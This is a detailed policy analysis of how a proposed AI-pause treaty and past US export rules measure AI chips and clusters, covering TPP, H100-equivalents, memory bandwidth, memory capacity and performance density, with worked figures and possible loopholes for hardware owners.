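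| Quota | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient, per year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| One vetted company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One vetted company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The last column comes from dividing by 15,824. The results are so round that regulators very likely chose the quotas in H100s and then converted them. If so, they also treated the two units as interchangeable.

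The quotas for vetted companies did not count toward the country's own allocation. They rose every quarter until 2027, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep each cluster about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. The treaty's limit has no scheduled increases, since its purpose is to stop the frontier from advancing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) prescribes calculating a recipient's total by "adding the individual TPP" of the eligible chips. A chip counts only if it meets the main export threshold: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A treaty using this method would not have to count office computers, but an owner could build a large cluster from chips just below the threshold without any of them being counted.

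The Bureau of Industry and Security also asked some exporters for a figure similar to MIRI's cluster measure. When they notified the Bureau of certain sales to embargoed countries, they had to state whether the chips would go into a computing cluster and, if so, the combined TPP of all the chips in the finished cluster.

Chips stopped counting toward the quotas when they failed or were lost, but broken chips still count under the MIRI draft. The stricter rule makes sense for a treaty because a state could hide chips by reporting them lost.

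The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, complained in April that the quotas gave India and Luxembourg the same allocation and let a single large cloud company use up a country's whole quota, leaving nothing for its competitors. Both complaints are about how the bureau divided the total, so they would also apply if it had counted in chips or dollars.

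The association also raised the problem of double counting. A separate rule presumed that advanced wafers and unpackaged dies were controlled chips, and wafers and dies often cross several borders before they become finished products. In the association's hypothetical example, hardware with a true TPP of 900,000 used up 2.7 million points of quota across several countries. The association added that some factories could not calculate TPP because the rule barred them from relying on specifications from designers who lacked government approval. The treaty would track chips from fabrication onward, so its drafters would also have to deal with double counting. They could solve it by giving each processor a serial number early and adding its TPP only once, to the total of the country where it is currently located.

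The association also called the yearly exemption of 26.9 million points outdated. Some of its members had nearly quadrupled the TPP of their products in two years. The exemption covers 1,700 H100s but only 498 B300s. This is a defect in a trade rule meant to let ordinary sales through, but a treaty that limits capacity should allow fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the quotas, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The quotas show that a government can write a law that adds up TPP across manufacturers and borders, but the totals were never tested against smuggling or false declarations.

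### "Effective" capacity and the ageing yardstick

The MIRI draft limits a cluster's "aggregate effective computing capacity", which it bases on the sum of the chips' TPP, a theoretical peak. Because of the word "effective", the owner of 30 H100s that typically reach 40% of their peak could argue that they count as only 12 H100-equivalents. The draft's method of calculation rightly rules this out, since owners can improve their software after an inspection, but deleting "effective" would be safer.

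The sum also ignores how well the chips work together. Thirty-two H100s in one building count as 32 whether the links between them are fast or slow, although they would train a large model much faster with fast links. Here too the sum is an upper bound on the cluster's performance. An owner with a slow network may find this unfair, but the owner could upgrade the network by buying better cables.

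Scher and colleagues chose Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, because it was already a common unit for comparing computing capacity. The chip's age matters less than it might seem, because the constant is a fixed number and inspectors would never need a working H100. The name can mislead, since an H200 also counts as one H100-equivalent of computing capacity despite its larger memory.

The more serious difficulty is that chips keep getting faster. Aguirre warns that a fixed limit will therefore catch smaller and smaller clusters and eventually single GPUs. The best NVIDIA chip had a TPP of 4,992 in 2020 and 54,000 in 2025, an increase of about 60% a year. At that pace, a single chip would exceed 16 H100-equivalents a little over three years after the B300. At the pace the Semiconductor Industry Association reports for some of its members, it would take just over two years. Consumer chips would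 follow some years later, and the limit would begin to catch the hobbyists whom Scher and colleagues wanted to leave alone. Raising the limit would spare them, but it would also let violators finish a forbidden training run sooner.

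## Counting memory bandwidth

The H200 moves 43% more data per second between its memory and arithmetic units than the H100, but the chips have the same TPP. Whether a treaty should count that difference depends on how much time a chip spends waiting for data during the work the treaty restricts.

### Why a chip waits for its memory

A large model's parameters sit in the memory stacks beside the processor, because the die itself has room for only a tiny fraction of them. To use a parameter, the chip copies it onto the die, multiplies it and soon overwrites it with another. It fetches the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so a job takes as long as the slower of the two activities:

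time = the larger of (operations / peak rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Engineers describe a job by its operations per byte, the amount of arithmetic it does on each byte it fetches. A chip's balance point is its arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth, about 295 operations per byte for the H100 in FP16 (989 TFLOP/s divided by 3.35 TB/s). Memory bandwidth limits the speed of jobs below 295 and arithmetic rate limits those above it, so raising the rate that isn't the limit doesn't make a job faster. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) gives a lower balance point for the H200, about 206. FP8 doubles the H100's arithmetic rate but not its bandwidth, which raises the balance point to 591.

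Language models work in two phases that need different amounts of memory traffic per operation. In prompt processing (also called prefill), the model reads the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches for every token in the prompt. In token generation (decode), the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to load all the weights and the stored results of the conversation for each new token, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains. According to *FengHuang* (2025), generation needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prompt processing for Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

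### One user and many users

Suppose one H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, for a single user. Every token requires reading about 70 GB, so the bandwidth allows at most

3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. At its FP8 rate, the H100 could do this arithmetic for about 14,100 tokens per second, but it is using only a third of one percent of that capacity. A chip with twice the TPP and the same memory would be no faster.

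Even 48 is optimistic, because real software falls short of peak bandwidth, as it does of peak arithmetic. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single-user generation on several chips. With the small model Qwen-2.5-7B and 2,048 tokens of text, the H100 reached 27% of the speed its bandwidth should allow, and NVIDIA's much slower L4 reached 81%. Fixed software delays probably take up a larger share of the time on a chip that finishes each step quickly.

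Companies that serve a model to the public rarely run it for one user at a time. They batch requests, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everybody's next token. For the same 70-billion-parameter model:

| Users in the batch | Operations per byte | Tokens per second, all users | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 32 | 766 | 5% |
| 64 | 128 | 3,063 | 22% |
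| 295 | 590 | 14,100 | 100% |
| 600 | 1,200 | 14,100 | 100% |

On this count bandwidth stops mattering at about 295 users. But the table leaves out the key-value cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for every earlier token and rereads for each new one. Users can share the weights but not their caches. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 16,000 tokens has a cache of about 2.6 GB at 8 bits. As more such users join, the caches come to outweigh the weights, and each newcomer adds bytes and operations in the same proportion. The ratio then levels off at about 70 operations per byte, far below the balance point. (One H100 couldn't hold even four of these caches beside the model, which is a matter of memory size.)

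At least with this kind of model, then, memory bandwidth limits the generation of long texts however many users there are. Developers can ease this limit by changing the model. Somala writes in *Ban the H20*, an essay in favour of tighter US export controls, that DeepSeek's attention method cuts the cache by more than 90%. That shifts the limit for short and medium-length texts back toward arithmetic, but memory bandwidth still limits the generation of very long ones.

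### The H100 against the H200

Comparing the H200 with the H100 is a convenient way to test the effect of memory bandwidth because both chips contain the same logic die. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the H200 has a sixth memory stack and uses a more advanced type of memory. These changes raise its memory capacity as well as its bandwidth, so the comparison can't completely isolate bandwidth's effect.

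In 2024, NVIDIA published inference results from MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark suite, and followed with training results a few months later. It did not give batch sizes. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center, is independent of NVIDIA and used the largest batch that ran stably on each chip. The H100 it tested was a less common version with 94 GB of memory and 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth, half the H200's. All the Erlangen figures below, and NVIDIA's inference figure, are for chips limited to 700 watts.

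| Workload | Model | H200's gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Llama 2 70B | up to 28% | NVIDIA |
| Inference | Llama 3 8B | 10% | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 2 70B | 14% | NVIDIA |
| Pre-training | Llama 3 8B | 13% | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
| Training an image generator | Stable Diffusion v2 | 32% | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
| Training an image classifier | ResNet-50 | 45% | *AI Application Benchmarking* |
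| Training a graph neural network | RGAT | 47% | NVIDIA |

For training language models, the gain is 13 or 14%, even in the Erlangen test, where the bandwidth doubled. This decently supports Scher and colleagues' ranking of operations per second above memory. The last three rows show that the ranking wouldn't hold for every kind of neural network, but the draft is mainly aimed at language models.

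NVIDIA attributes its inference gain partly to bandwidth and partly to memory capacity, since the 70-billion-parameter model no longer has to be split between chips to run at its best. It also reports that once these limits are removed, the H200 is limited by its arithmetic speed. More bandwidth would then add little. With special cooling and 1,000 watts per chip, NVIDIA's gain rises to between 43 and 45%. This roughly matches the 43% difference in bandwidth, but the final increase came from the extra power.

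The 10% for Llama 3 8B is odd. The H100 produced 2,191 tokens per second, which takes about 35 TFLOP/s, or under 4% of its FP16 peak. Since it had spare arithmetic capacity and twice the bandwidth made little difference, something else, perhaps software overhead, must have limited both chips. The power limit also mattered, as the H100 was the faster of the two at pre-training at 400 watts.

### Generating text during training

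The draft lets people keep running existing models, so fast generation is a concern mainly because reinforcement learning, a form of training, involves it. Developers have the model write many answers to each problem, score them, and adjust the parameters so that better answers become more likely. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning.

Generation takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, and its share grows as answers get longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model with answers capped at 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with caps of 32,000 or more. *RollPacker* (2025) reports 71% for generation, 7% for scoring and 22% for updating the parameters. In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62%, also with a cap of 16,000. *Learning as Reasoning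 Unfolds* (2026) found at least 50% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four older A40 chips. All four papers propose ways to make reinforcement learning more efficient, so they may favour settings where generation is slow. But a survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), collects similar figures, from about 70% to over 90%, and finds a lower share where answers are short.

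These are shares of time. Generation's share of operations is much smaller, because generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. If the model trains once on each token it generates, generation is a quarter of the operations. In that case, with RollPacker's times, the chips do arithmetic about a tenth as fast while generating as while updating, and they average 29% of the updating rate over the whole process.

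That changes how long a violation would take. The 73 days that sixteen H100s need to reach the post-training cap assume half of the FP8 peak throughout. If only the updates run at that speed, reinforcement learning takes about 250 days to get there. More bandwidth shortens this. If generation sped up in full proportion to the H200's bandwidth, the whole process would run

1 / (0.71/1.43 + 0.29) ≈ 1.27

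times as fast, and sixteen H200s would need about 195 days. The estimate assumes that operations spent on generation count toward the cap, which the definition suggests but does not state.

A gain of 27% is probably on the high side, since memory isn't the only thing that slows generation. *SortedRL* (2026) names limited HBM bandwidth as the main constraint, but many chips also sit idle when they all have to wait for the longest answer before the update can start. TAILROLL's software, which targets those slow answers, cut generation time by 34%, slightly more than the 30% that the H200's bandwidth could save at best. Batching also makes bandwidth less limiting. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives 8,000 answers per step as typical for a model with 32 billion parameters. Spread over 64 chips, that is 125 answers each, enough to use each fetched parameter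 many times.

### The case for a bandwidth limit, by workload

IFP's *The H20 Problem* recommends adding memory bandwidth to the US export rules, alongside TPP and performance density. It argues that developers now use inference to create training data and for reinforcement learning, so chips that are good at inference help build frontier models. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that training needs both high TPP and high bandwidth, while bandwidth often matters more than TPP for inference. According to Somala, chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50% in training.

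All three aim to limit China's ability to run AI models as well as to develop them. The MIRI draft doesn't aim to limit running them, so part of that case doesn't apply to it. The draft doesn't prohibit a company from answering customers' questions with an old model, however much bandwidth the company has.

For pre-training, the measurements support Scher and colleagues. Prompt processing also depends mostly on arithmetic, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that it underused the H200's bandwidth. TPP becomes inaccurate for reinforcement learning with long answers, by up to about a quarter for the H200.

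Synthetic data may be the analysts' best example. An owner could spend months generating text on unmonitored chips and later train a model on it. Generating the text doesn't adjust any parameters, so it seems to fall outside the draft's definition of a training run, and its operations would not count toward any cap. Memory bandwidth would largely determine how much text the owner could produce.

The error also grows if manufacturers design chips for generation. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an H100 with half its cores and found that generation took only 22% longer. Two such chips would count as one H100-equivalent but generate text about 1.6 times as fast as one H100. NVIDIA's H20, made for the Chinese market, has much less computing power still relative to its memory bandwidth.

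A bandwidth limit for clusters would be easy to calculate. Sixteen H100s have a total of 53.6 TB/s, and a limit set at that level would allow 11 H200s instead of 16. The draft's separate limit on memory size already allows only nine. The two limits overlap because each HBM stack adds both capacity and bandwidth. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, and an H200 takes about 29. As long as manufacturers keep using HBM, limiting either capacity or bandwidth will largely limit the other.

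Replacing TPP with bandwidth would be a mistake. Somala estimates that arithmetic performance triples every two years, while bandwidth grows by a factor of 1.6. A bandwidth limit alone would permit six NVIDIA B300s, which have 8 TB/s each, compared with four under TPP. The gap would widen with each generation.

### Chips that a bandwidth limit would misjudge

HBM is a form of DRAM, memory that sits on separate chips from the processor. Some accelerators instead keep the model in SRAM, which is on the processor die and is much faster but takes up far more silicon per bit. Groq's first chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM with 80 TB/s of bandwidth, and no DRAM. A rule that counts only DRAM bandwidth would score it at zero. Counting SRAM bandwidth as well would make it worth 24 H100s, which is no better, since it takes 305 of these chips to hold the 70-billion-parameter model.

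TPP works well in this case. Groq lists 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives each chip a TPP of 6,000. The 305 chips therefore come to 116 H100-equivalents, and inspectors would cover them. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow 42 chips, with less than 10 GB of memory in total. Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, claims 21,000 TB/s for its WSE-3, so a single one would count as more than 6,000 H100s by SRAM bandwidth.

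Other kinds of memory raise the same problem of definition. *HyPAIC* (2026) proposes a personal computer that runs trillion-parameter models from high-bandwidth flash, which is not DRAM either.

Chips built for prompt processing have the opposite imbalance, with a lot of computing power and little memory bandwidth. HyPAIC reports that data centres commonly put prompt processing and generation on separate machines, and *ReFlow* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning systems increasingly split generation and updating in the same way. This gives manufacturers a reason to use cheaper memory in chips that don't handle generation. NVIDIA's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025 for long prompts, uses GDDR7, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards. SemiAnalysis puts it at about 20,000 TFLOP/s in dense FP4 and 2 TB/s. It is therefore worth 5.1 H100s by TPP but only 0.6 by bandwidth. A bandwidth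 limit of 53.6 TB/s would let an owner keep 26 of them, which together have the TPP of 131 H100s.

If drafters count bandwidth, they should give it a separate limit from arithmetic, so that a cluster exceeding either limit is monitored. According to McGuire, US controls on single chips work this way. Averaging the two measures would score the Rubin CPX at 2.8 H100s, leaving almost half of its arithmetic uncounted because its cheap memory lowers the average.

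## Counting memory capacity

The first version of the MIRI draft covered a cluster only if its computing capacity exceeded 16 H100-equivalents. On 9 April, MIRI's post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the draft would also cover clusters with more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB at 80 GB each. MIRI had concluded that a limit on computing capacity alone left too much room for training spread over many small sites. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) set out the case for the change a month later.

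The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It still has the older wording. Its *Article II* defines a covered cluster by computing capacity alone, so two versions of the treaty now differ in which clusters they cover.

According to Rahman, every earlier threshold for reporting clusters also ignored memory. Under a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025, for example, regulators proposed that companies report clusters above 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 300 gigabits per second. That computing threshold is about 6,300 times the FP16 rate of MIRI's limit.

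MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a large model and multiplies the number of sites by five. Both figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. Rahman also estimates that the number of sites rises by a factor of about five, but that the cost rises by roughly 50%, for a model trained with 10^25 operations. The lower cost figure seems safer to use because it is more recent and applies to a model of a stated size.

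The number of sites probably matters more than the money. Each site needs premises, purchases and technicians, which gives inspectors another chance to find the operation. Even so, Rahman rates the memory limit as only moderately effective against both states and private groups. MIRI's summary of the study lists limits on unregistered hardware alongside other countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblower programs.

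### What has to fit in memory

Training a model takes several times as much memory as storing it. For every weight (another name for a parameter), the chips also hold a gradient, which is used to work out the direction and size of the next adjustment. Adam, a common optimizer (the procedure that makes the adjustments), stores two more values per weight, a running average of its gradients, called momentum, and a running average of their squares, called variance. It usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights too, because 16 bits are too few to record the smallest adjustments.

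*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) calculates that training takes at least 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weights of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, take 3 GB, but training it takes at least 24 GB. *Memory Requirements*, in the documentation for Microsoft's DeepSpeed training software, gives a total of 18 bytes because it assumes 32-bit gradients. Rahman estimates that a site at the limit could hold a model of at most about 91 billion parameters, at 14 bytes each. The last column below shows one way to get that number.

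| Bytes per parameter | Rajbhandari and colleagues | DeepSpeed | 8-bit weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the arithmetic | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Momentum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Largest model in 1,280 GB | 80 billion | 71 billion | 91 billion |

These model sizes are a little too high, because the chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer. Rajbhandari and colleagues give about 60 GB of activations for GPT-2 when it processes 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens at a time. Recomputing most of them when needed cuts this to about 8 GB but adds 33% more computation. Even with recomputation, a model with 100 billion parameters needs around 60 GB. Memory also breaks up into pieces too small to use, and in extreme cases training ran out of memory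 with over 30% still free.

However, developers keep finding ways to store less per parameter, so a fixed limit in gigabytes allows larger models over time. DeepSeek, for instance, kept momentum and variance in 16 bits when it trained its V3 model. That would cut the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 12 and raise the largest model under the limit to 107 billion parameters.

How does a limit on model size relate to a treaty that caps operations? A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 80 billion parameters then gets 1.6 trillion tokens, and training it takes

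6 × (80 × 10^9) × (1.6 × 10^12) ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 operations

At 91 billion parameters, the training compute comes to almost exactly 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins. This is probably a coincidence, since MIRI chose 1,280 GB to match the memory of 16 H100s, but it is a better argument for 1,280 GB than the H100 match is.

The rule of thumb only shows how to get the best model from a given number of operations, and developers often depart from it. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That also took about 7 × 10^23 operations, but by the 16-byte count the model and its training records need only 128 GB, a tenth of the limit. A memory limit alone would therefore do little to stop somebody from training a small model for a very long time, so the treaty still needs the limit on arithmetic.

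Memory is a tighter constraint on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so it needs only as much arithmetic as a fairly small model. But at 16 bytes per parameter, its training state fills 10.7 terabytes, the memory of 134 H100s. Many of the strongest recent models have this design, so a rule that counts only arithmetic underestimates the hardware they need.

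The memory limit is weaker against the retraining of existing models. Adjusting every weight of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take about 6,500 GB, far above the limit. But common fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added weights, so most of the memory is used to hold the original weights, which take up 810 GB at 16 bits each.

### Fifty A100s or sixteen

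The amendment reduces the number of 80 GB A100s an owner can keep outside the declared facilities from 50 to 16. An 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of its arithmetic rate. Under the first version of the definition, 50 A100s counted as 50 × 4,992 / 15,824 ≈ 15.8 H100-equivalents, although they have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s.

| | 50 A100s | 16 A100s | 16 H100s |
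|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents of computing | 15.8 | 5.0 | 16 |
| Memory | 4,000 GB | 1,280 GB | 1,280 GB |
| Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter | 250 billion | 80 billion | 80 billion |
| Days to 10^23 operations, at half the FP16 peak | 148 | 464 | 146 |
| Covered by the first version | no | no | no |
| Covered by the amended version | yes | no | no |

The memory limit also slows this owner, because 16 A100s need 15 months instead of five to reach the post-training cap of 10^23 operations.

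The memory threshold also covers more ordinary owners than Rahman suggests. Rahman expects the burden to be minimal, because workstations with four to eight GPUs, single servers with 640 GB and rented machines for running models all stay well below the threshold. (One sentence of the study gives the threshold as 4,000 GB, or "usually 17 or more" chips. Seventeen 80 GB chips have 1,360 GB, so the 4,000 is surely a slip for 1,280.) But many university groups bought A100s. A department with three servers of eight 80 GB A100s has 1,920 GB and would have to move them into a declared facility, even though they amount to only 7.6 H100-equivalents of computing. The first version would have exempted the department even with six servers. The added burden may be justified, but drafters should expect universities to object.

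The A100 also makes the inspector's job slightly harder, because NVIDIA sold it with either 40 GB or 80 GB of memory at the same arithmetic rate. An inspector who sees "A100" on a register can work out its TPP but not its memory. An owner may keep 32 of the 40 GB version. Otherwise memory is easy to count, because gigabytes don't depend on a choice of number format.

### Which memory counts

The amended sentence covers clusters with "accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", but the treaty defines an H100-equivalent as a unit of computing capacity, in operations per second. The meaning becomes clear only in a later sentence, which says that 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. It would be simpler to write "more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory".

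The treaty needs to define "GB." Memory makers count in powers of two, and each of the H100's five stacks holds 16 × 2^30 bytes. If a gigabyte means a billion bytes, 16 H100s have a nominal 1,374 GB and exceed a limit that MIRI wrote to exempt them. The treaty could avoid this by counting the capacity stated in the manufacturer's specification.

A larger question is whether "accelerator memory" means only high-bandwidth memory or includes other types. MIRI's post explains the change as a limit on "high-bandwidth memory", but the definition printed in the same post uses the term "accelerator memory". Rahman uses both terms in one sentence and treats rendering farms with graphics memory as exempt, which fits the narrower reading. A court or an inspector would have to go by the treaty text, which supports the broader reading.

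The main question is whether to count graphics memory (GDDR). Counting it would make no difference for a gaming card like NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB and a TPP of about 5,285. The computing limit allows 47 of these, which together have 1,128 GB, less than the memory limit. But counting it would affect older workstation cards. The RTX A6000 of 2020, popular with film and design studios, has 48 GB and a TPP of only about 2,500. A studio with 27 of them would have 1,296 GB and would come under the treaty with little more than four H100-equivalents of computing.

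That supports MIRI's narrower wording, but naming one technology gives chip designers a reason to use another. In October 2025, Qualcomm announced the AI200, an accelerator for running language models that supports 768 GB of LPDDR, the kind of memory found in phones, on each card. A limit on HBM alone would count none of this memory. HBM is also used outside AI. Fujitsu put 32 GB of it on the A64FX, the processor in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, so 41 of these processors would exceed the limit, though together they have about half the arithmetic capacity of a single H100.

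Memory that an accelerator shares with a host processor (the ordinary processor that runs the rest of the machine) is harder to account for. DeepSpeed's *Zero Redundancy Optimizer* describes software that divides the training state between GPUs and host processors. With the optimizer's records in host memory, by DeepSpeed's estimate, a 40 GB GPU can handle a model of about 11 billion parameters, which would need 176 GB by the 16-byte count. The limit on accelerator memory therefore restricts model size less than the table of model sizes implies. Dividing the state this way does slow training. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving data back and forth took up to half of the training time.

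Counting host memory would close this gap but create a worse problem. NVIDIA's standard server with eight H100s comes with 2 terabytes of host memory, so a single server would exceed the limit, although the treaty is meant to exempt two. In many laptops, the processor and the graphics circuits share one pool of memory. *Article II* lists GPUs and NPUs (small AI circuits built into phones and laptops) among its AI chips, and it treats chips in the same place as a cluster. A school with 81 Apple M4 laptops of 16 GB each would then have 1,296 GB and fall under the treaty. All 81 laptops together come to 1.6 H100-equivalents, based on the 38 trillion 8-bit operations per second that Apple claims for the AI circuits in each M4.

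On-chip memory adds little to the total, but the treaty should explicitly exclude it. An H100 has 50 MB of cache, so the sixteen in two standard servers have 0.8 GB, just enough to put those servers over the memory limit. Excluding on-chip memory creates no loophole, because chips that rely on it, such as Groq's, reach the computing limit long before the memory limit.

The best reading is probably that the treaty counts all memory attached directly to an accelerator, whether HBM, GDDR or LPDDR, but only for chips above the single-product threshold it needs anyway. This would include the AI200 if its arithmetic is fast enough, and exclude the school's laptops. Where the accelerator and the host have separate memories, only the accelerator's would count. NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a GPU with up to 144 GB of HBM to a host processor with up to 480 GB of LPDDR, would then count as 144 GB at most.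 AMD's MI300A has both kinds of processor in one package with a single 128 GB pool of HBM, all of which would count. Whether the film studio's hardware counts would depend on where the drafters set the threshold for single chips.

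## Judging a chip by its silicon: performance density and transistor count

The drafters could state the threshold for single chips in TPP alone. US regulations also include two measures of the silicon itself, performance density and transistor count. Transistor count is an estimate of how much circuitry a factory has put into a package.

### Speed per square millimetre

performance density = TPP / applicable die area

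A technical note in the export rules, reprinted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines applicable die area as the total area, in square millimetres, of all the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, the channel that carries the current lies flat in the surface of the silicon, while in newer ones it stands up as a fin or is stacked in thin sheets. Most chipmakers switched to fins at the generation they call 16 or 14 nanometres, so logic dies from older processes don't count. The exclusion is probably meant to stop manufacturers from adding very cheap silicon to lower a chip's performance density.

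NVIDIA gives the A100's die size as 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0, compared with the H100's 19.4.

In a package with several logic dies, all of them count toward the die area, including those that do no matrix arithmetic. AMD's MI300X has eight computing dies of about 115 square millimetres each, stacked on four dies of about 370 square millimetres each that hold cache and connections. Its performance density is therefore 20,900 / 2,400, or about 8.7. If only the computing dies counted, it would be about 23. The MI300X has a third more TPP than the H100 but less than half the density.

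The definition is also unclear about newer memory. Each HBM stack sits on a base die that controls it, which memory makers used to build on their own memory processes. For the latest generation, HBM4, TSMC makes SK Hynix's base die on a process with fin-shaped transistors. The bureau calls such a die a "logic integrated circuit" in its note on HBM, so on a literal reading its area might count. Five base dies of about 120 square millimetres each would cut the H100's density from 19.4 to 11.2 without slowing it down. A treaty that used density would have to exclude base dies explicitly.

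### Cutting a controlled chip into pieces

The United States replaced interconnect speed with performance density in October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The Commerce Department said the change was meant to stop buyers from matching a controlled chip with a larger number of smaller data-centre chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had also learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 controls were nearly as good for training AI models as those that were.

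If a manufacturer split the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the main US limit of 4,800, and the four together could do as much arithmetic as one H100. But each chip would also have a quarter of the H100's area, so its performance density would still be 19.4, and all four would exceed the density limit.

The density limit applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Density doesn't depend on size, so without a minimum the limit would cover very small processors. Intel's Core Ultra 200V laptop processors, for example, perform up to 120 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 960. Their two main logic dies total about 186 square millimetres, which gives a density of 5.2, not far below the A100's. It would take more than 16 of these processors to match the TPP of one H100.

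The minimum TPP of 1,600 leaves a gap, since an H100 cut into ten chips would have a TPP of 1,582 per chip and would not be covered. Ten small chips are a much less attractive product than four larger ones, because the buyer has to package, power and connect all ten. The minimum also gets out of date. Intel claims 180 trillion operations per second for its next generation of laptop processors, or a TPP of 1,440, so ordinary laptops may soon pass the minimum.

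### What a density limit would do in a treaty

A treaty that adds up TPP needs performance density less than an export rule does, because four quarter-size H100s add as much to a cluster's total as one whole H100. Splitting a chip helps its owner only if the pieces fall below the single-chip threshold and so aren't counted. A density limit could prevent that, but it would have no other use in a treaty, since density doesn't measure the size of a cluster.

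It would do the job in an odd way, though:

| Chip | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 (workstation card, 2020) | 2,480 | 628 | 3.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| RTX 4070 (gaming card, 2023) | 1,864 | 294 | 6.3 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |
| B300 (2025) | 54,000 | about 1,600 | about 34 |

If the treaty used the US thresholds of 1,600 for TPP and 5.92 for performance density, the film studio's 27 RTX A6000s would not count, but an RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card with less TPP and a quarter of the memory, would. The RTX 4070 has a higher performance density than an A100, mainly because NVIDIA made it on a newer process. The US rule leaves it uncontrolled by exempting chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. MIRI's drafters want to avoid relying on a chip's purpose, so they would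 have to do without this exemption or accept a test they distrust.

A chip's performance density also rises when a newer manufacturing process shrinks it, even if it gets no faster. The H100 is made on a 5-nanometre-class process. SemiAnalysis puts the transistor density of one version of N3E, TSMC's next major process, about 56% higher. If the whole H100 shrank accordingly, it would measure about 520 square millimetres and its performance density would rise from 19.4 to 30. TSMC claims a further 15% gain in transistor density for the process after that, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, which would bring the H100's performance density to about 35. These figures are upper limits, because N3E's memory cells are no smaller than those of the 5-nanometre generation and a processor contains many of them. Even so, a fixed limit on performance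 density covers weaker and weaker chips as factories improve. It also favours a country whose factories are behind, because a chip with the same performance takes up more silicon there.

Manufacturers can lower a chip's performance density by adding silicon. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 and the H100's density has an area of about 242 square millimetres. To bring the density below 5.92, the designer has to enlarge the chip to 794 square millimetres, adding 552 that do no arithmetic but can hold cache. At roughly $17,000 for a 300-millimetre wafer, a common estimate for this process, the extra silicon costs about $130, plus the cost of a larger package. That is small compared with the price of an H100, which sells for around $30,000. The main drawback is that the buyer needs more than three such chips to match an H100.

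An inspector needs the TPP, the die area and the manufacturing process to check a density figure, but specifications seldom give all three. The process determines which dies count toward the area, and an inspector can't identify it by looking at the package.

### The foundry's problem

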